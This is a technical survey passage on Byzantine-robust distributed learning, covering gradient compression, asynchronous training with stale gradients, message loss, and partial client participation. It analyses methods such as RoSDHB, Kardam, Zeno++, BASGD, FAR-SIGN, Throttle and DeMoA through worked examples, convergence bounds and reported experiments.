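Proofs for majority vote rely on assumptions about the honest workers' gradients. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition that these gradients are identically distributed, with a single peak. A single peak is not enough, since a lopsided distribution can have a positive mean and a negative median. If the noise is also symmetric around the true gradient, each honest sign is more likely to be right than wrong.

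Let $q$ be the probability that an honest sign is right. If attackers always vote the wrong way, the right side wins on average when their share satisfies

$$\delta<\frac{2q-1}{2q}$$

With normally distributed noise and a true gradient as large as the noise's standard deviation, $q$ is about 0.84 and voting withstands up to 41 per cent attackers. When the gradient falls to a tenth of that standard deviation, $q$ is about 0.54 and the limit is 7 per cent. Voting therefore tolerates a smaller fraction of attackers as the model approaches the optimum.

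With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the votes balance when the true gradient is about $0.32\sigma$. This equals the median's error in the earlier example, because the majority sign is the sign of the median when the number of workers is odd. Sending signs greatly weakens the attack compared with plain averaging, where one attacker can do unlimited damage, so the interaction effect is negative. Signs add no protection if the server already takes the median.

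In Zhu and Ling's experiments, sign descent failed against almost all attacks on the simple classifier and didn't converge even without attackers. They attribute this to accumulated compression noise. Sign descent also takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, which by itself can prevent convergence.

### Who sets the format

Majority vote limits attackers because the server counts every message as +1 or −1, whether or not the workers compress their gradients. If the server accepted any number, an attacker could send a million even while honest workers sent only signs to save bandwidth. The server could also receive uncompressed gradients and take their signs itself, which would limit attackers but save no bandwidth.

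Sparse formats restrict attackers less, because an attacker can still put a value of any size in each entry it is allowed to send. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that a server can ban any worker that sends more than $k$ entries, and Zhu and Ling assume that attackers follow the compression rule to avoid being recognised. BROADCAST did slightly better under attack than its uncompressed counterpart, which Zhu and Ling attribute to this restriction.

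An attacker can also choose which entries to send. If 50 honest workers each send a random tenth of their entries, only about five send any given entry. Twenty attackers can all pick that entry and outnumber the honest senders four to one. If the server counts only the values it receives, the attackers control the median. If it counts missing entries as zeros, the attackers are in the minority, but the median is usually zero.

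Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem in their algorithm, RoSDHB, by having the server draw one random set of $k$ entries per round and accept only those from every worker. The server then scales these entries up, keeps a running average for each worker and applies a robust rule to the averages. All honest workers report on the same entries, so different choices of entries no longer widen the spread among honest workers. Workers also don't have to send the entries' positions.

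When heterogeneity has a fixed limit, compression and attackers add separate terms to the bound for RoSDHB. If heterogeneity can grow with the gradient, attackers also increase the compression term, by at most one sixth under the conditions of the proof. The compression term vanishes as training continues.

Gupta and colleagues compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, where each worker chooses for itself which entries to send. Ten honest workers trained a digit classifier alongside one or three attackers, with each worker sending a tenth of the entries and the server combining the messages using the trimmed mean. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach each accuracy, averaged over five runs.

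| Accuracy | RoSDHB, 1 attacker | RoSDHB, 3 attackers | Byz-DASHA-PAGE, 1 attacker | Byz-DASHA-PAGE, 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.0 | 22.8 | 70.2 | 117.0 |
| 86% | 23.0 | 37.6 | 135.8 | 168.0 |
| 88% | 32.0 | 53.0 | 201.3 | Not reached |
| 90% | 56.8 | 90.8 | Not reached | Not reached |

RoSDHB is much faster than Byz-DASHA-PAGE, but the figures don't show that attackers slow it down proportionally less. With two more attackers, RoSDHB needs 75 per cent more rounds to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and Byz-DASHA-PAGE needs 67 per cent more. Part of the gap in speed may come from the step sizes of 0.16 for RoSDHB and 0.008 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which Gupta and colleagues tuned without attackers.

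In the reported experiments, extra attackers also slowed RoSDHB more when workers sent fewer entries, as the theory predicts. Byz-DASHA-PAGE showed no consistent pattern. All the comparisons include at least one attacker, so they show the effect of adding more attackers but not the full interaction between attacks and compression.

These robust methods all rely on a server. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) studies compressed screening for attackers in decentralised learning, where each agent has to check its neighbours' messages itself. Honest agents in such a network already hold different models, and compression errors make their messages differ more. By Ye and colleagues' inequality, this can increase an attacker's influence, just as privacy noise does. Agents can still jointly choose which entries to send without a server. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a server and its workers could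 generate each round's choice from a shared random seed. Neighbours could do the same and reject any message that contains other entries.

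## Late updates and the attackers who exploit them

Agents that wait for one another in every round learn only as fast as the slowest of them. In asynchronous training, a server instead applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and returns the new model to the worker that sent it, while the other workers keep computing with older models. Their gradients are therefore stale when they arrive. Staleness limits the step size even when every worker is honest, and it gives attackers opportunities they don't have in synchronous training.

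### How much delay a step size allows

Suppose the loss is a quadratic with curvature $a$ and every gradient is $\tau$ updates old. With step size $\eta$, the model's distance $e_t$ from the optimum follows

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-\eta a\,e_{t-\tau}$$

and shrinks to zero only if

$$\eta a<2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2\tau+1)}\right)$$

The limit is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one step and about 0.28 with a delay of five. For long delays it is roughly proportional to $1/\tau$.

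At the limit, the model oscillates around the optimum with constant amplitude. An oscillation that advances by an angle $\theta$ in each step satisfies $e^{i\theta}-1=-\eta a\,e^{-i\theta\tau}$. The two sides have the same length if $2\sin(\theta/2)=\eta a$, and the smallest angle at which they also point the same way is $\theta=\pi/(2\tau+1)$. Substituting this angle into the first condition gives the formula.

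With the squared-distance loss from the earlier examples, the curvature is 1. If the target is 6, a step size of 1 with a fresh gradient moves the model to the target in one step. If every gradient is one step old, the model cycles through 0, 0, 6, 12, 12, 6, because the server is still applying an old gradient when the model reaches 6. The step size of 0.1 used earlier is stable with a delay of 15 steps but not with 16.

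### What honest workers can expect

Delays vary in practice. Older analyses of asynchronous gradient descent assumed a maximum delay, and their guarantees worsened as that maximum grew. In 2022, Koloskova and colleagues and Mishchenko and colleagues independently removed this dependence, as *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

A single slow worker does little harm because its gradients are rare. If one of ten workers needs a thousand updates' worth of time for each gradient, that gradient is very stale, but the server receives only one like it per thousand updates. The average staleness with ten workers is at most nine, however slow the slowest worker is. For $n$ honest workers with the same data, Otsuka and colleagues bound the average squared gradient after $T$ updates by the order of

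$$\sqrt{\frac{L\sigma^2F_0}{T}}+\left(\frac{LF_0}{T}\right)^{2/3}\big((n-1)^2G^2\big)^{1/3}+\frac{LF_0}{T}$$

where $G$ limits the length of the gradients and the other symbols have their earlier meanings. Staleness appears only through $n-1$ in the second term. That term falls faster than the noise term in front of it, so in long training runs noise matters more than delay.

Guarantees for networks without a server can be much weaker. In *DRACO*, by Jeong and Kountouris, the agents of a wireless network train and transmit at random times. Each agent adds the updates it receives to its own model and ignores any that arrive after a deadline. At regular intervals one agent acts as a temporary hub, and its neighbours replace their models with the hub's.

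The bound for this method contains a noise term $\sigma^2$ and a heterogeneity term $n\zeta^2$, which don't shrink however long training lasts. Its first term is also at least $8nLF_0$ for the step sizes allowed in the proof, whereas the squared gradient norm of the starting model is at most $2LF_0$. Unless the unstated constants are very small, the bound therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement on the starting model.

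The experiments are more encouraging. With 25 agents, DRACO was more accurate than four other serverless methods and sent fewer messages. Raising the deadline from 0.3 to 10 seconds sped up learning, but raising it further brought no more gain. Jeong and Kountouris attribute this to the very stale updates that a longer deadline allows.

### How delay helps an attacker

Staleness makes honest workers' gradients differ even without noise. Suppose the target is 6 and the model has moved from 0 through 0.6, 1.14 and 1.63 to 2.06. Five honest workers, each using a different one of these models, send gradients of −6, −5.4, −4.86, −4.37 and −3.94. The median is −4.86. Two attackers who both send −6 shift it to −5.4, and no test that checks each value separately can catch them, because an honest worker also sent −6. With fresh gradients, all five honest workers would send −3.94, and the two attackers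 couldn't move the median.

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, illustrate how a stale gradient can resemble a malicious one. On a conference poster, they describe asynchrony as a kind of Byzantine behaviour. This resemblance hides attackers less well as training settles, because the spread that delay causes among honest gradients depends on how far the model has recently moved.

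A median also needs several messages to compare, but an asynchronous server handles them one at a time. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Zeno++* that collecting a few successive messages doesn't solve this, because the same attacker may have sent them all. Damaskinos and colleagues proved that no method can withstand even one Byzantine worker if delays have no limit and the server accepts any number of successive gradients from one worker, because the attacker can keep sending while every honest message is still on its way. The proof doesn't cover servers that can check messages against their own data.

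Attackers also gain influence by sending updates more often. If 2 of 10 workers are attackers and each sends eight times as often as an honest worker, they supply 16 of every 24 updates, or two thirds. Suppose every update moves the model by the same amount, with honest updates moving it towards the optimum and false ones away from it. If every worker sends once per round, the model advances by $8-2=6$ steps per round. If the attackers send eight times per round, it retreats by $16-8=8$ steps. Limiting the size of each message does not prevent this, since the false updates are no larger than the honest ones.

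If six of ten workers are attackers, but each sends updates a tenth as often as an honest worker, the attackers supply only 13 per cent of the updates. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) therefore measures the strength of an attack by the Byzantine share of updates, $\lambda$, rather than the share of workers.

### Testing whether gradients change smoothly

Kardam, the method of Damaskinos and colleagues, screens each gradient as it arrives. It relies on the fact that a smooth loss has gradients that change only a little when the model moves a little. The server computes the ratio

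$$\frac{\|g-g'\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

where $g$ is the new gradient, $g'$ the one it applied just before, and $x$ and $x'$ the current and previous models. It keeps a similar ratio for each worker, based on that worker's own last two gradients. If the server expects up to $f$ attackers among $n$ workers, it accepts the new gradient only if its ratio is no higher than the level that separates the $n-f$ lowest workers' ratios from the $f$ highest.

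Suppose the target is 6 and the model has just moved from 2 to 2.4 after a gradient of −4. An honest gradient is now −3.6, so the gradient and the model have both changed by 0.4, and the ratio of the two changes is 1. If an attacker reverses the gradient to 3.6, it has changed by 7.6 and the ratio is 19.

A second filter limits flooding. The server considers each new gradient together with the last $2f$ it accepted, and rejects the new one if any $f$ workers sent more than $f$ of these $2f+1$ gradients. With three attackers ($f=3$), at least four of any seven consecutive accepted gradients come from honest workers. Kardam also gives less weight to staler gradients.

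The method requires that fewer than a third of the workers be attackers and that the server know who sent each message. Xie and colleagues object that a Byzantine worker could fake its identity. Damaskinos and colleagues leave open whether the flooding filter is too harsh, since it can make the server accept updates from workers more or less in turn, so that fast honest workers lose their advantage.

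Gradient noise weakens the smoothness test. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, two honest gradients typically differ by about 4.2 because of noise alone. In the example, this raises the honest ratio from 1 to about 10, much closer to the attacker's 19. Noise also limits the proof, which shows that accepted gradients point roughly the right way on average only while the true gradient is longer than the noise. The proof therefore guarantees little near the optimum. Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, count Kardam among the methods that are guaranteed only to get near a point where the gradient is zero.

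Kardam's filter also rejects honest gradients. With 10 workers and $f=3$, it accepts 70 per cent of updates when every worker is honest. Attackers who send very smooth but useless gradients take up places under the threshold, so the server uses only four of the seven honest workers. In *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, Yang and Li (2020) trained an image classifier with three Byzantine workers who sent reversed gradients. Kardam rejected about the same share of honest gradients as of malicious ones, and training didn't converge.

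### Checking against trusted data

In Zeno++, the method of Xie and colleagues, the server has a small trusted dataset and computes its own gradient $v$ on it. It rescales each arriving gradient $g$ to the length of $v$ and accepts it if

$$\eta\langle v,g\rangle-\rho\|g\|^2\ge-\eta\epsilon$$

The first term estimates how much the step would reduce the loss on the trusted data, and $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ set how strict the test is. Because $g$ and $v$ have the same length, the test depends on the angle $\theta$ between them:

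$$\cos\theta\ge\frac{\rho}{\eta}-\frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

With $\rho/\eta=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0$, the server accepts gradients within 60 degrees of its own. It tests each message separately, so the test doesn't depend on who sent the message, how late it is or how many attackers there are, even if they are in the majority.

A positive $\epsilon$ lets through more of the honest gradients, but it also makes the test useless near the optimum, where $v$ is short. With $\epsilon=0.1$ in the example, every gradient passes once $\|v\|^2$ falls below about 0.067, even one that points opposite to $v$. Rescaling keeps each resulting step short, but an attacker can send many such gradients.

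Xie and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient can fall like $1/\sqrt T$ under Zeno++. Their proof shrinks the step size $\eta$ like $1/T$ and $\rho$ no faster than $1/\sqrt T$. The ratio $\rho/\eta$ therefore keeps growing, and in long training runs the test becomes too strict for any gradient to pass, even one identical to $v$. So the proof doesn't show that Zeno++ can reach this rate in practice.

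AFLGuard (Fang et al., 2022) also checks updates against trusted data on the server. Dahan and Levy consider the need for such data a practical obstacle for both AFLGuard and Zeno++. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that Zeno++ is unsuitable for many uses, including federated learning, where the data usually stay with the workers. If the trusted data differ from the workers' data, the server may also reject honest gradients because they point towards a different optimum.

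### Waiting for enough messages to compare

Yang and Li's method, BASGD, gives up some speed so that the server can use a median or a similar rule again. The server assigns each worker to one of $B$ buffers and stores that worker's gradients there. Once every buffer contains at least one gradient, the server uses a robust rule to combine the buffers, updates the model and starts again.

In buffered asynchronous SGD (BASGD), an attacker can corrupt only the buffer it is assigned to, however many updates it sends. To withstand $f$ attackers, the server needs at least $2f+1$ buffers. Several workers can share a buffer, and the server then has to wait only for the fastest of them. With a single buffer, BASGD reduces to ordinary asynchronous training, which has no protection against attackers.

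The server may wait a long time for every buffer to receive a message. If each message is equally likely to go to any of 25 buffers, this takes about 95 messages on average, because many go to buffers that already have one. Attackers can also delay every update by sending nothing if nobody else shares their buffers.

Dahan and Levy's method avoids the wait by having the server store the latest message from every worker. Whenever a new message arrives, the server combines all the stored messages with a robust rule, such as a median, that weights each worker by the number of updates it has sent. Each message is a running average of the worker's gradients, so a worker that has sent more updates has averaged out more noise.

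Ordinary momentum would mix in gradients from outdated models, so each worker computes the gradient of its new data point at both the old model and the new one, and adds the change to its average. Suppose the target is 6, the worker's last model was 3 and its average is −3.2, which is 0.2 away from the true gradient of −3. The model is now 4, and the new data point is 6.5. Its gradient is −3.5 at the old model and −2.5 at the new one, so the worker adds 1 to its average and gets −2.2. The true gradient is now −2, so the error is still 0.2 and the model's movement hasn't added to it. The full rule also gives the new gradient a small weight, which gradually reduces the old error.

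For convex losses, Dahan and Levy bound the final loss above the minimum by the order of

$$\frac{G^*D+LD^2\bar\tau\sqrt{1+c}}{T}+\frac{D\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1+cn}}{\sqrt T}$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed models, $G^*$ the length of the gradient at the best allowed model, $\bar\tau$ the average over training of the longest current delay, and $\tilde\sigma$ the noise plus an allowance for irregular delays. The factor $c$ describes the attackers' influence on the rule and can be zero when there are none.

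Attackers increase both the delay and noise terms in this bound, but they increase the noise term more. With 17 workers and 30 per cent Byzantine updates, $c$ is about 0.92 for the best rule analysed, ignoring constants. Attackers then multiply the delay term by about 1.4 and the noise term by about 4. The delay term also shrinks faster as training continues, so delay alone helps attackers less in the long run than noise does.

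The proof requires each worker's longest delay to be at most a fixed multiple of its shortest, and Byzantine updates to be a minority at all times. Otsuka and colleagues object that the second condition rules out flooding by assumption. Weighting workers by their number of updates makes flooding more dangerous. In the example with 2 attackers among 10 workers, the attackers get two thirds of the votes in the weighted median, but would get only a fifth in an unweighted one.

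Dahan and Levy found that weighted rules were more accurate than unweighted ones on an image task with 17 workers, 8 of them Byzantine. But the Byzantine workers, 47 per cent of the total, sent only 30 or 40 per cent of the updates, so the weights reduced their influence. It would be a harder test if attackers sent more than their share of updates.

### Running averages and signed steps

FAR-SIGN, by Paul and colleagues, updates the model after every message without buffers or trusted data. In the simplest version, each message estimates the slope of the loss for a single parameter. The server keeps a running average $y$ for each combination of worker and parameter. When worker $l$ sends a new estimate $Y$ for parameter $i$, the server does two things:

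1. It moves parameter $i$ by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that the sign of the existing average $y^{(l)}_i$ indicates is downhill.
2. It updates the average to $y^{(l)}_i+\beta\,(Y-y^{(l)}_i)$.

A false message can therefore move a parameter no further than an honest one can, as in majority voting with signs. The running average also removes majority voting's weakness to skewed noise. If an honest worker's estimate is −1 in four cases out of five and +6 in the fifth, most of the raw signs are negative, but the running average approaches the true slope of +0.4, so its sign becomes correct. This requires $\alpha$ to shrink faster than $\beta$, so that the averages keep up as the model changes.

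The proof for this method allows arbitrarily long delays, provided that all delays stay below some random quantity whose square has a finite average, which makes extremely long ones rare. For workers that report on every parameter, attackers must also be a minority. The average length of the gradient then falls like $n^{-1/4+\epsilon}$ after $n$ updates, for any small $\epsilon>0$, which is close to the best possible rate even without attackers. If workers can only evaluate the loss and must estimate slopes from pairs of nearby values, the exponent is $-1/6+\epsilon$. Both bounds contain a factor that grows with the number of workers and parameters and exceeds a billion for the small network in the experiments, so they describe long-run behaviour rather than the time a real model needs.

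The basic algorithm also assumes that all workers are equally likely to send the next message. If they aren't, the server has to divide each worker's step by the frequency of that worker's messages. Otherwise, the two flooding attackers in the earlier example would cast two thirds of the votes. This correction requires the server to know each worker's sending rate, which an attacker can change during training.

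Paul and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 51 workers, of whom 12, or 24 per cent, were Byzantine. They compared FAR-SIGN with six robust rules that used 25 buffers, as in BASGD. All methods estimated gradients from pairs of loss values. The table gives the time to reach 80 per cent accuracy and the highest accuracy, averaged over five runs. The baseline columns show the best result among the six rules.

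| Attack | FAR-SIGN, time | Baseline, time | FAR-SIGN, accuracy | Baseline, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 s | 223 s | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Small shifts within the honest spread | 19 s | 266 s | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Random values | 15 s | 205 s | 88.6% | 87.5% |
| Constant values | 24 s | 249 s | 89.0% | 87.2% |
| Reversed signs | 37 s | 233 s | 86.9% | 86.0% |

FAR-SIGN was always much faster, although the paper's introduction overstates the margin by giving 223 to 420 seconds for the fastest baseline. The attacks slowed FAR-SIGN proportionally more than the fastest baseline. Reversed signs more than tripled FAR-SIGN's time but hardly changed the baseline's.

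The experiment shows little about staleness, because every worker computed its estimate on the current model and no message arrived late. FAR-SIGN was faster because it updated 64 parameters after every message, while the baselines reconstructed full gradients and waited for all the buffers to fill. The researchers also split the data almost uniformly among the workers, matching the proof's assumption that all workers have the same objective. With different objectives, signed steps would tend towards a median of the workers' targets instead of their mean, as majority voting does.

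### Soft throttling

Otsuka and colleagues designed their method, Throttle, for malicious workers who flood the server. These workers may know everything and send anything, and the proof sets no limit on their share of the updates. Throttle reduces a worker's influence each time it sends another gradient within the same round:

1. A worker's first gradient in a round gets a weight of $1/n$, the second $1/q$, the third $1/q^2$ and so on, where $q$ is greater than 1.
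2. The server clips first gradients around a reference point based on the previous round, and limits the length of later ones.
3. When every worker has sent at least one gradient, the round ends. The server discards all computations in progress and restarts every worker from the current model.

A worker's total weight in a round can't exceed $1/n+1/(q-1)$, however often it sends. A very large $q$ leaves only the first gradients, as in synchronous training, while a $q$ close to 1 gives almost ordinary asynchronous training. The limit is loose for small $q$. With 25 workers, one attacker's total weight can reach 2.04 for $q=1.5$ and 10.04 for $q=1.1$, while all the workers' first gradients together have a weight of 1.

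The guarantee reflects this. If there are $b$ attackers among the workers, the average squared gradient may retain an error of the order of

$$\left(c\,\delta\sigma^2+\frac{G^2b^2}{(q-1)^2}\right)\theta$$

where $\delta$ is the share of Byzantine workers, $c$ a constant of the robust rule and $\theta$ the number of rounds divided by the total weight of the steps. The second part comes from asynchrony and remains even without gradient noise. With 5 attackers among 25 workers and $q=1.5$, it is at least about $2G^2$, although no squared gradient can exceed $G^2$. A useful guarantee therefore needs a larger $q$, which sacrifices some of the benefit of asynchrony.

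In tests on handwritten digits with 5 attackers among 25 workers, flooding attackers supplied between a third and 94 per cent of all updates. Throttle stayed accurate when several other methods failed. It did poorly against only one of the standard attacks, Empire, in which attackers send a reversed multiple of the honest average. Its accuracy there was only about 60 per cent in both reported results, compared with 96 per cent for BASGD with momentum and 94 per cent for Dahan and Levy's method. Otsuka and colleagues expect momentum to narrow this gap but haven't tested it.

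Without attackers, Throttle also beat ordinary asynchronous training on a simple regression problem with 40 workers, even when one worker paused for a hundred times its computing time after each gradient. But the comparison was by number of gradients, not by time, and each round still had to wait for the slow worker.

An attacker may do more damage to Throttle by sending nothing than by flooding the server with messages. A round ends only when every worker has sent something. If one attacker sends nothing, the weights of all the others keep shrinking and the model soon stops changing. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it measures progress by the total weight of the steps, which also stops growing. A time limit would restore progress, but the server would have to exclude slow honest workers along with the silent attacker.

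### Asynchronous learning without a server

Kardam, Zeno++, AFLGuard, BASGD, FAR-SIGN, Throttle, and Dahan and Levy's method all rely on an honest central server. Jeong and Kountouris's DRACO needs no server, but they assume all agents are honest and leave malicious ones to future work.

Attackers could exploit two of DRACO's features. When an agent becomes the temporary hub, its neighbours copy its model without checking it, so a Byzantine hub could replace all their models at once. DRACO also limits how many messages an agent accepts in a given period, but the limit applies to all senders together. A neighbour that floods the agent with messages could use up the whole allowance and block updates from honest neighbours.

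The agents in Dibaji and colleagues' work on delayed consensus keep only the latest value from each neighbour, so a neighbour gains no weight by sending more often. The same rule would work for models and would stop flooding, but delay would still let an attacker use late messages to show different values to different neighbours. A server that holds the only current model isn't open to this deception, because there are no separate honest models for the attacker to make diverge.

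## Lost messages, absent participants and links dropped on purpose

When a message never arrives, the receiver has to decide what to do with the weight it had reserved for the sender. Suppose two agents hold 0 and 1 and average them equally. If both messages arrive, both agents move to 0.5. If the message from the agent at 1 is lost and the agent at 0 keeps its own value, they end the round at 0.5 and 0, and the network's mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Further averaging can't restore the original mean, because neither agent still holds the missing amount.

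If each message has a 30 per cent chance of being lost, the two agents still eventually agree. The value they agree on averages 0.5 but varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. In training, a single error of this kind fades because new gradients keep pulling the models back. The error persists if messages are lost more often in one direction than the other, because agents with more reliable outgoing links then have more influence.

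### Two ways to keep the mean

The first repair is to drop messages in pairs. If one direction of a link fails, both agents ignore the link for that round and add its weight to the weight on their own values. The mixing matrix stays doubly stochastic, so the mean doesn't change, but agreement takes longer. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each link survives a round with probability $p$, the spectral gap of the average mixing matrix is $p$ times the original gap. For the three agents in a line, a 30 per cent chance of losing each link reduces the gap from 0.33 to 0.23.

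Both agents have to know that the link failed, and an acknowledgement can also get lost. Su's *On the Convergence Rate of Average Consensus and Distributed Optimization* therefore studies links that fail in one direction only, with senders that don't know how many of their messages got through.

The second repair, push-sum with running totals, works under these conditions. Each agent holds a value and a weight, which starts at 1. In every round it splits both equally among itself and the agents it sends to, then adds the shares it receives to those it kept. It estimates the mean by dividing its value by its weight. Each message contains the total of all the shares the sender has assigned to that receiver so far, rather than only the latest. The receiver subtracts the last total it received from that sender and adds the difference, so the next message to arrive also delivers the shares from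 any lost messages.

In the example with 0 and 1, suppose B's message to A gets lost in the first round only.

| | A: value, weight | A's estimate | B: value, weight | B's estimate | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 1, B's message lost | 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Round 2 | 0.75, 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

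*Robust Asynchronous and Network-Independent Cooperative Learning* (Mojica-Nava, Yanguas-Rojas and Uribe, 2020) applies this method to agents that must decide which of several hypotheses best fits their observations. Messages can be late or lost, and agents can update at different times. The proof assumes that delays are bounded, messages arrive in order, and a link can fail only a limited number of times in a row. Under these assumptions, every agent's belief in the wrong hypotheses shrinks exponentially, and the long-run rate doesn't depend on the shape of the network.

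The guarantee for push-sum itself is very loose. For two agents and a link that never fails twice in a row, its constants allow the error to take nearly 300 billion rounds to halve, although the agents in the table agreed in three rounds.

Lost messages also do little lasting harm in server-based training. *Distributed Learning over Unreliable Networks* (2018) analyses a system in which every message between a worker and a server has a fixed probability of being lost. Training converges at a rate comparable to that on a reliable network, and the loss rate matters less as the number of servers grows.

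### Why these repairs don't stop a liar

Push-sum preserves the sum of everything the agents put in, including false values. If a Byzantine agent adds 100 to its running total once and behaves honestly afterwards, the other agents spread the extra 100 among themselves and never remove it. A robust rule that discards suspicious shares is hard to add to push-sum, because discarding an honest share removes its value and weight from the network, just as packet loss does.

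If a man in the middle alters a single running total, the next genuine total corrects it, which limits the damage. But messages carry a time stamp, and the receiver ignores any message older than the last one it accepted. An attacker who forges a time stamp far in the future can therefore block all later messages on that link.

*Network Fault-tolerant and Byzantine-resilient Social Learning via Collaborative Hierarchical Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mclaughlin, Ding, Su and colleagues, 2023) addresses packet loss and Byzantine agents in the same kind of network. Its agents also choose among hypotheses. For packet loss, it develops a hierarchical version of push-sum that reaches the average even when links fail often. A related paper by the same group, *Byzantine-resilient Collaborative Hierarchical Non-Bayesian Learning*, divides the agents into sub-networks that exchange information through a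 server, so that information doesn't have to cross a large network link by link.

### How loss gives attackers a majority

Suppose an agent has seven honest and three Byzantine neighbours. If 30 per cent of the honest messages get lost and all the Byzantine ones arrive, the attackers supply at least half of the messages the agent receives in about 13 per cent of rounds, because at most three honest messages get through. If the attackers' messages get lost just as often, this happens in about 6 per cent of rounds. If the agent also counts its own value as an honest message, the attackers supply at least half in only about 3 per cent of rounds, even when all their messages arrive.

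How much the attackers gain from lost messages depends on how an agent combines those it receives. An agent that takes the median can end up with a value the attackers chose. BRIDGE, which uses the trimmed mean, would discard the three largest and three smallest neighbouring values. When only three honest messages arrive, the agent discards all the values it received and keeps its own. It learns nothing from its neighbours in that round, but the attackers can't mislead it. Under such a rule, message loss slows learning without making it less safe, as long as the agent trims a fixed number of values rather than a fixed share of those that arrive.

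A jammer can choose which messages get lost. Random loss of 30 per cent removes an average of 2.1 of the seven honest messages per round. A jammer with the same average can block four messages in 53 per cent of rounds and none in the others. The attackers then supply at least half of the messages in those 53 per cent of rounds, four times as often as under random loss. If the jammer can block four messages in every round, an agent using BRIDGE gets no information from its neighbours.

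Jamming can also mislead agents without any false messages. Suppose seven honest neighbours send the values 1 to 7. If two random messages get lost in each round, the mean of the remaining five is still 4 on average. If a jammer always blocks the 6 and the 7, both the mean and the median fall to 3. When agents have different data, the jammer doesn't need to read the messages, because it can block the same agents every time. In the line of three agents with targets 0, 6 and 12, blocking everything that C sends means A and B learn only from their own targets, so their average settles at 3 instead of 6. No robust rule can prevent this, because every message that arrives comes from an honest agent.

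### Remembering absent participants

In server-based training on phones, many clients are absent from any given round because they are offline or because the server saves bandwidth by asking only a random sample to take part. With 25 clients, of whom five are Byzantine, and a 10 per cent chance of selection for each, the attackers outnumber the honest clients in the sample in about 7 per cent of rounds. With a 50 per cent chance of selection, this happens only about once in 2,200 rounds. But a single such round may ruin the model, and the longer training lasts, the more likely it is to include one.

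Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, solve this by having the server remember absent clients. Their algorithm, DeMoA, uses worker momentum, the running average of gradients that leaves attackers less noise to hide in. The server keeps the latest momentum of every client and applies a robust rule to all of them in each round, so the share of Byzantine values always equals the share of Byzantine clients. If $p$ is the probability of selection, each stored momentum changes as follows:

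$$m_i^t=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1}+\alpha\,g_i^t & \text{if client } i \text{ takes part}\\(1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means a longer memory. An absent client's momentum shrinks every round, which limits how long an outdated or false value can influence the model. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $p=0.1$, less than 8 per cent of the momentum remains after 50 rounds of absence.

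A simpler rule would leave the momentum of absent clients unchanged. Otsuka and colleagues argue that this adds variance, but their formula adds the squared lengths of the old momentum and the new gradient, whereas the variance depends on the difference between them. If the old momentum and new gradient are both 1, the simpler rule returns 1 whether or not the client takes part, while DeMoA returns 1.45 if it does and 0.95 if it doesn't. Over many rounds under DeMoA, honest clients with identical, noise-free gradients would hold momenta that differ with a standard deviation of about 0.48. Random participation therefore acts like gradient noise and makes attackers somewhat harder to distinguish from honest clients, although attackers can no longer form a majority.

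The proof's limit on the share of attackers shows a similar dependence:

$$\delta<\min\left(\frac12,\ \frac{1}{60\,c\,\big(B^2+\alpha(1-p)\big)}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the constant of the robust rule, and $B$ describes how fast the differences between clients grow with the gradient. Otsuka and colleagues give the example $c=10$, $B=0$ and $\alpha=1$. With a selection probability of 0.1, the guarantee holds only if fewer than one client in 540 is an attacker, whereas with full participation it would hold for any minority of attackers. They consider the condition mild because the limit on attackers doesn't go to zero however few clients take part. The limit also loosens in long training runs with noisy gradients, where the proof uses a smaller $\alpha$.

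If $\zeta$, the part of heterogeneity that remains when the overall gradient is zero, is itself zero, the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds is at most of the order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{LF_0+c\delta\sigma^2}{pRT}}+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{c\delta\,\big(LF_0+\sigma^2/R+c\delta\sigma^2\big)}{pT}}+\frac{\Gamma' LF_0}{pT}$$

where $R$ is the number of honest clients and $\Gamma'$ is a factor of at least 1 that doesn't depend on $T$. The number of rounds always appears as $pT$, the average number of messages each client sends. Selecting a tenth of the clients therefore takes about ten times as many rounds to make the first two terms equally small, with the same total number of messages. Otherwise an error of order $c\delta\zeta^2$ remains, as it does with full participation, and fewer participants don't increase its order.

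Five of the 25 clients were Byzantine and used five attacks, including shifts small enough to stay within the spread of honest clients' messages. The researchers trained a digit classifier with half of the clients per round and a larger image model with a tenth, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Two standard methods that used only the selected clients collapsed when combined with a clipping rule. The digit classifier collapsed by the fourth pass through the data, and the image model during the first. DeMoA was the most accurate method in most settings. A variant of Byz-VR-MARINA for partial participation was mostly stable but less accurate, and it was unreliable when clients had different data.

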